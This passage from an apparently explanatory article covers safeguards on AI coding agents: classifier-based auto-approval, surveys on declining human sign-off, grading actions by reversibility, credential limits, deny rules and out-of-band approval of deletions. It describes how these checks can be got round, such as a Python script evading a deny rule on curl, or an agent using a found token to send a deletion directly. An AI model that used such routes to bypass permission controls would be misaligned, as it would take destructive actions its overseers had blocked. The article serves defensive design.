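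A classifier also cannot confirm that the user has the authority to permit an action. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode by having an agent propose calls that its task did not need. Auto mode allowed every call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. That is reasonable if the classifier's job is to recognise what the user wants, but a separate role check must then establish what the user is allowed to do.

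### Fewer human sign-offs

Two surveys suggest that organisations are quickly giving up human approval of AI actions. Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. JumpCloud, which sells identity and access management, surveyed 800 IT leaders in the UK and US. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an article by a JumpCloud manager, reports that a quarter of their organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier.

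Both vendors benefit from concern about uncontrolled agents, and neither figure shows whether automated review replaced the missing approvals. Fixed limits do not seem to have replaced them. When Illumio asked respondents for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the least common answer.

### Actions that need a fixed rule

Sharma and colleagues grade unnecessary actions by whether anyone can undo them and whether they affect other people or money. They give an irreversible action that affects others 27 times the weight of a harmless read. A similar scale can help a company decide where a reviewer's judgment is enough. A developer can reverse an edit to a draft that a classifier wrongly allowed, but nobody can restore production data that was deleted along with its backups.

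An agent that never needs to delete production data, change its own permissions or switch off logging should have no credential that allows these actions, so that they fail even if a reviewer approves them by mistake.

Rules inside the coding agent are a useful second barrier. In Claude Code, a deny rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern, such as any command that starts with `curl`, a program for sending web requests. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips other checks. But a rule against `curl` does not cover a Python script that sends the same request. Anthropic has also introduced "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier must refuse even if the user asks for them. The classifier still has to recognise such an action, which it did not always do in Anthropic's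 March test.

Some irreversible actions, such as retiring an old database, are a legitimate part of the job. A named person with authority over the data should approve them. OWASP notes that a downstream system can itself require this approval. The hosting company could then hold the deletion until that person confirms it through a separate channel, even if the agent found a token and sent the request directly. If the approver clicked "allow" out of habit, a delay like Railway's 48 hours would still give the shop time to recover.
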